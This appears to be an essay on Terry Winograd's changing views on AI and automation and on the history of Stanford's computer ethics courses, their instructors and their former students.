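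He has changed his mind about some of the other effects of automation. In 2017 he dismissed the fear that robots would take people's jobs as simple Luddism. In his 2025 talk he put income disparity at the top of his list of concerns and quoted the AI researcher Geoff Hinton's prediction of massive unemployment. He told The Almanac, a local newspaper, that major social unrest was very likely within the next couple of decades, with computers playing a part. He said that whether AI improved jobs or eliminated them was "an economic and business decision" and would not be determined by technology.

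This complicates another remark in the same piece: "What machines take over depends on what you let them take over." The people who lose their jobs seldom decide what to let machines do. Winograd advised keeping AI away from work where human care is what matters, but a business under pressure to cut costs may not follow that advice. In 1991 he had been reluctant to argue outside his expertise, but by 2025 much of his case consisted of economics and social philosophy.

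Winograd began the Topos talk, on 30 October 2025, by complaining that the argument between AI's "boosters" and "doomers" diverted attention from problems that already existed or soon would. These included inequality, surveillance, the loss of trust in information, and machines replacing human company. One example was Grem, a talking toy that told a four-year-old girl it loved her. He said AI accelerated such problems but did not cause them.

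Winograd quoted Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, to show how long people had been making dramatic forecasts. Minsky was badly wrong about the date, but his error was a poor reason to put off thinking about very capable machines in 2025, when they were much closer.

Winograd followed a slide on autonomous weapons with slides on SDI, CPSR and Parnas. He probably connected them because both kinds of system leave a decision about killing to software when people would be too slow to make it. He also listed the "depersonalization of violence" and "abandoning responsibility" among his concerns. These objections would apply even to a weapon that worked perfectly, so they go further than CPSR's old argument about errors and testing.

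He compared people deciding what to do about AI to rafters on a fast river, who could get out of the water, dam the river or go with the flow. He showed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it would be safe. But his own strategies were for "getting downstream and avoiding the rocks", which suggests that he preferred guiding AI's development to stopping it. These strategies included regulation, such as California's new law on AI transparency and the European Union's AI Act.

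He was more doubtful about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. In his view, the usual approach rests on a "naïve assumption" that there are general human values which someone can put into words. People with a list of values are tempted to think they have settled what matters and can leave a machine to optimise for it. Winograd quoted Rousse and Spivak, who argue that caring is something people do rather than something they have. Raising a child, for example, has no optimal solution that parents could specify in advance.

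Winograd proposed instead to work incrementally with "guardrails", which steer a system away from particular kinds of response. Designers then don't have to write down everything that matters, and they can add a guardrail when they discover a new problem. But they still have to decide which responses are bad enough to prevent, and people will disagree about that too. Guardrails also work best against harms that somebody has already thought of, and CPSR had found the same weakness in plans to test SDI.

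## What happened to the course, and did it influence students who entered technology?

Eric Roberts took over the course when Winograd gave it up for lack of a philosopher. Roberts had been the first full-time computer scientist on the faculty of Wellesley College, and had then spent five years at a computer company's research laboratory in Palo Alto. In *Eric Roberts*, an oral history, Roberts (2022) credits Winograd with encouraging him to accept a post at Stanford, where he started in September 1990. They had worked together in CPSR, and Roberts later served as its president for six years, according to Lesiv. His CV, on Stanford's website, lists a talk he gave at Stanford in March 1989 on "Professional responsibility and computer science". That topic was Winograd's part of the syllabus, and the course probably began that year.

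Roberts also directed the department's undergraduate programme from 1990 to 2002, so someone who cared about the ethics course had authority over what computer science students learned. It's unclear exactly when he took over the course or when its title changed to "Computers, Ethics and Public Policy".

He kept the moral theory, and students wrote essays comparing Kant with the utilitarians in the first weeks. They then studied intellectual property, hacking, civil rights, privacy and monopolies, and had to complete a project and a paper of 10 to 15 pages by the end of the quarter. The catalogue entry that Roberts reproduces on his course page still included two old CPSR themes, the reliability of complex systems and the responsibility of professionals for the consequences of their work.

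The student projects on the same page show how interests changed. Those from 1995–96 include autonomous weapons, electronic vote counting and the Clipper Chip, a government plan for encrypted telephones that officials could unlock. In 2000–01 one group wrote about the music-sharing service Napster. None of the 43 titles from 2010–11 mentions war or weapons, but two are about digital currencies, one is about WikiLeaks and one is "Entrepreneurship @ Stanford". Titles are limited evidence of what students argued, but military work was clearly no longer the obvious subject.

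### Students who had to be there

By the time Roberts took over, computer science majors had to study ethics. He wrote in a report that his first year teaching the course was a "negative" experience. As enrolment grew, many students seemed to him to regard the class as "time taken away from their start-up".

This is a teacher's impression, and some of those students may have learned more than they showed, but it is a believable effect of the requirement. Winograd and Nissenbaum's students had chosen the course, whereas Roberts also had to reach people with no interest in it.

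Lesiv points out that in 2018 a student could satisfy the requirement with a general ethics class that never mentioned computers. Stanford Engineering later described a rule requiring its majors to take at least one course on technology in society. Many but not all of those courses dealt with ethics.

Roberts retired from Stanford in the mid-2010s and taught a course with the same title at Reed College in Oregon in 2018–19. At Stanford, several people taught the course in turn. Keith Winstein, a computer scientist, taught 150 students in the winter of 2018. That spring the instructor was Dev Bhargava, a master's student who had been a teaching assistant for the course three times. Lesiv reports that the department would not have offered the course that quarter without him. Nobody from the department observed his teaching in the first four weeks. Bhargava had only a bachelor's degree in computer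 science, and Winograd himself had not felt qualified to teach the material alone.

Winstein and Bhargava replaced the essays on Kant with current cases and short memos. In *Time Out for Ethics*, Béchard (2019) reports that Winstein wanted students to recognise when a situation raises an ethical question, work out what is right, and persuade others to do it. For their projects, some students taught ethics in local high schools and others handed out pamphlets about net neutrality.

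The emphasis on persuasion makes sense for future employees. Roger Boisjoly, the rocket engineer whose talk Winograd kept on tape, recognised the danger to *Challenger* but failed to convince his managers. But students who learn mainly to write persuasive memos may be less able to judge whether their position is right. Comparing moral theories is one way to practise that.

Stanford University's *CS 181/181W* (2024), the web page for that spring's class, describes how Winstein and his colleague Chris Gregg taught it. They assigned 400-word memos and gave a lecture on utilitarianism. One unit, "Silicon Valley Inc.", covered working in the technology industry, and another covered responsibility, then disasters and major failures. They admitted up to 125 students but still ran the class as a discussion, calling on students without warning.

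### A second course

Early in 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Stanford would offer a new course on ethics, public policy and computer science. Lesiv's article was partly a reply to that report, since a course with almost the same name had existed for about thirty years. Political scientists Rob Reich and Jeremy Weinstein, computer scientist Mehran Sahami and research fellow Hilary Cohen developed the new course. They first taught it in 2019 as CS 181, and it became CS 182 the following year.

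Students worked in turn as programmers, policymakers and philosophers. For one assignment they wrote a memo to Stanford's leaders about regulating self-driving vehicles on campus, and for another they simulated political polarisation on social media, according to Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly and think about* (2019). A third concerned Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whom a judge had sentenced partly on the basis of a company's secret program for predicting reoffending. Students examined data from journalists at ProPublica, who had found that the program disproportionately gave black defendants high risk scores.

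Reich told them that people can define fairness in different ways. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 50 people reoffend, and the program labels 50 people high-risk, 40 of them correctly. In the second, 20 reoffend, and it labels 20 high-risk, 16 of them correctly. The high-risk label is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, which seems fair. But the program has wrongly labelled 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20 per cent, and 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. Unless the program becomes more accurate, its designers can narrow that gap only by missing more reoffenders in the first group or wrongly labelling more people in the second.

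A student who took the 2019 course attacked it in *CS182*, an opinion piece in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. The writer complained of left-wing bias and of "armchair abstractions", such as a five-minute introduction to the political philosopher John Rawls. One classmate had met the fairness requirement in the reoffending assignment by making the program ignore previous convictions, probably the most useful information it had.

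The political complaint is hard to judge from one hostile account. The point about convictions is more interesting, because giving up accuracy for fairness is the kind of choice the assignment was meant to expose. If nobody made the student defend that choice, the exercise failed, though the idea behind it was sound. The complaint about shallow philosophy has some merit. Reich had told Lesiv that nobody could engage students by asking for an essay comparing Kant and Mill, and a course that covers three disciplines in about ten weeks can't cover any of them in depth.

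### What Stanford offers in 2026

Reich and Sahami taught CS 182 again in the winter of 2025–26. The syllabus, Stanford University's *CS182*, has units on decisions by algorithm, privacy, the power of private platforms, and frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The frontier AI unit includes national security and AI's effects on jobs. Students write a philosophy paper worth 20 per cent of the grade, or 30 per cent if they take the version that counts as writing training and revise the paper.

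The syllabus credits Winograd, Nissenbaum and Roberts as predecessors. It also rejects the common view that what other people do with a technology is solely their responsibility, and tells students to ask of every innovation, "What am I enabling others to do?" Winograd asked programmers much the same question in the 1980s. It's unclear whether the older CS 181 is still running alongside CS 182.

A separate programme, Embedded EthiCS, began in 2020 and puts short ethics exercises into ordinary technical classes. Bhargava had suggested something similar two years earlier, because a single course could not make up for the lack of ethics in all the others. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and former software engineer, was the programme's first fellow and worked on nine courses, according to Stanford News. For one course, students designed an algorithm to place a distributor's warehouses and decide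 who got one-day delivery. If they considered only existing demand, cost and efficient routes, the algorithm left out black neighbourhoods that lenders had historically refused to serve. The students then had to write a version that spread the service more evenly.

These exercises reach students who would never choose an ethics course, and reach them while they are making a technical decision. But the exercises can be very short, sometimes only one to five minutes, and they suit problems that a better algorithm can reduce. A student who wonders whether to work on a weapon at all needs a different discussion, and Creel said that many students wanted help finding the courage to refuse an order they thought wrong.

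Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which helped create Embedded EthiCS, still lists an embedded ethics fellowship and an undergraduate minor in ethics and technology among its programmes in late 2026. It also runs a version of Reich, Sahami and Weinstein's course for people already working in the technology industry, which took applications for a spring 2026 group, according to its page for applicants.

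### What former students have said

No student of Winograd and Nissenbaum's original course seems to have published an account of it. In *Terry Winograd*, another oral history, Winograd (2023) discusses his ethics courses and the students he advised, but only from the teacher's perspective. Bhargava, who took a later version, CS 181, told Lesiv that it was one of the most influential courses he had taken at Stanford, though he was teaching it by then. Jonathan Lipman, who took the 2019 version, said he had enjoyed using technical problems to explore much older questions about justice. Both spoke before they had started their careers, so their comments can't show whether the course influenced their later work.

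The famous people usually associated with Winograd knew him in ways other than through the ethics course. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn founder, who had studied symbolic systems, told strategy+business that Winograd was "probably directly responsible for me going to Oxford", where he studied philosophy because he had become convinced that nobody understood thought and language. He also said Winograd's questions got him interested in HCI, which led to his first real job, working on user experience at Apple. Hoffman was at Stanford at about the time the ethics course began and could have taken it, but he did not mention it, and the philosophy he described was about the mind rather than ethics.

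Larry Page, who co-founded Google, was one of Winograd's doctoral students. At a celebration of Stanford's HCI programme, he said he had looked into everyone he might work with and wanted only Winograd, who was a solid computer scientist and also cared about how people used computers. "I'm amazed that people think computers are about computers and not about people," he added. Page brought Winograd at least ten dissertation ideas, including self-driving cars, before settling on the links between web pages. Page remembers Winograd telling him that it was a good idea and he should do it. Winograd remembers telling him to try it but doubting that it would become a dissertation, which it never did.

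Page's testimony is about HCI and some very good research advice. Winograd also advised Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, whom strategy+business names but does not quote. Catalin Voss, a graduate student building an app to help autistic children recognise facial expressions, called Winograd a technology expert, adviser and "personal therapist all in one". Winograd had found a place for the project in the medical school after investors turned it down. This may be the closest any of these accounts comes to his ethical concerns, since he was helping someone build something he thought people needed.

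He also mentored at least half a dozen of Google's associate product managers, as the company calls some of its new recruits. He said he was still on good terms with many of them and they had done very well. None of them is quoted on what they learned from him.

Winograd told strategy+business that his view of the world was most visible in Google's products, through the hundreds of his former students who worked there. He argued that many of them had absorbed his assumption that technology should work for and with people, as well as function.

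It's plausible that some had. But Page chose Winograd because Page already cared about HCI, and other students probably chose him for the same reason, so Winograd can't have caused all their later attitudes. Winograd made a similar point about Stanford, saying that its reputation attracts people who "are going to do big things whether you meet them or not". The claim is also more about design than ethics. As the Coordinator showed, a program can suit its users very well and still give their managers more power over them.

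### Two hands out of 150

On the first day of the winter 2018 class, Winstein asked how many students thought they would write software that would affect people's safety. Cameron Ramos, who was there, told Lesiv that two of the 150 raised their hands.

This account comes from one student's memory, and a show of hands is a crude survey. Some students may have thought only of aircraft or medical machines, or been too shy to answer. Winstein asked on the first day, so the response doesn't show that his course failed. But it suggests that Winograd's idea of professional responsibility had not spread far through the major by then. Many of these students would go on to write software that large numbers of people relied on, and few seem to have thought of this as a safety issue. Winograd told Lesiv that the usual attitude among researchers, too, was "Oh yeah, I guess I should be thinking about that."

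Other students were more concerned, and some partly blamed their teachers. Noah Arthurs, who started a student group called EthiCS, told Lesiv that some professors seemed unaware that corporate research funding can create conflicts of interest. Computer science faculty could also spend one day a week working for technology companies, and the department would have struggled to keep them otherwise. Reich agreed that the arrangement raised ethical questions but said it was unclear what to do about them.

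Winograd himself had ties to companies. His CV lists him as a consultant to Flores's company from 1987 to 1996, which covers the years when he taught the ethics course. He consulted for Google from 2001 to 2012 and spent 2002–03 there on leave, where he joined the design team and worked on the project that became Gmail. Google paid him half in shares, and their rise in value allowed him and his wife to give generously to political campaigns and charities, many of them working for peace between Israel and Palestine.

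Nothing suggests that the money changed what he taught, and most of it came long after he had given up the course. But it fits poorly with one of his reasons for refusing military grants, that the Pentagon had too much influence over computer science. By the 2000s, companies like Google also had a great deal of influence over the field. He could reply that he was working on products he believed in, but that would answer only the worry about harm, not the one about influence. He also had a financial interest in Google when he described its products as carrying his values, which is another reason to want evidence from someone else.

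He criticised the industry despite his wealth. In June 2017 he gave a speech to the American Jewish World Service, a charity he supported. Marissa Mayer, a former student who had led the design team he joined at Google, introduced him. In the speech he praised *Geek Heresy*, a book by the former Microsoft researcher Kentaro Toyama. Lashinsky (2017), in *How Can Silicon Valley Help Save The World?*, reports that he approved of Toyama's view that technology companies mostly amplify changes already under way. He still thought charities could learn from technology investors, who make small bets on people likely to have a large effect.

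If Toyama is right, concern for users shapes a company's products only as far as the business has its own reasons to want it. A firm that makes money from easy-to-use software will welcome designers who think as Winograd does, at least until their concern for people conflicts with its business interests. Winograd later made a similar argument about AI and jobs to The Almanac. That view makes his claim about his former students at Google harder to defend, because even if they had all absorbed his values, they would not have decided the company's purpose.
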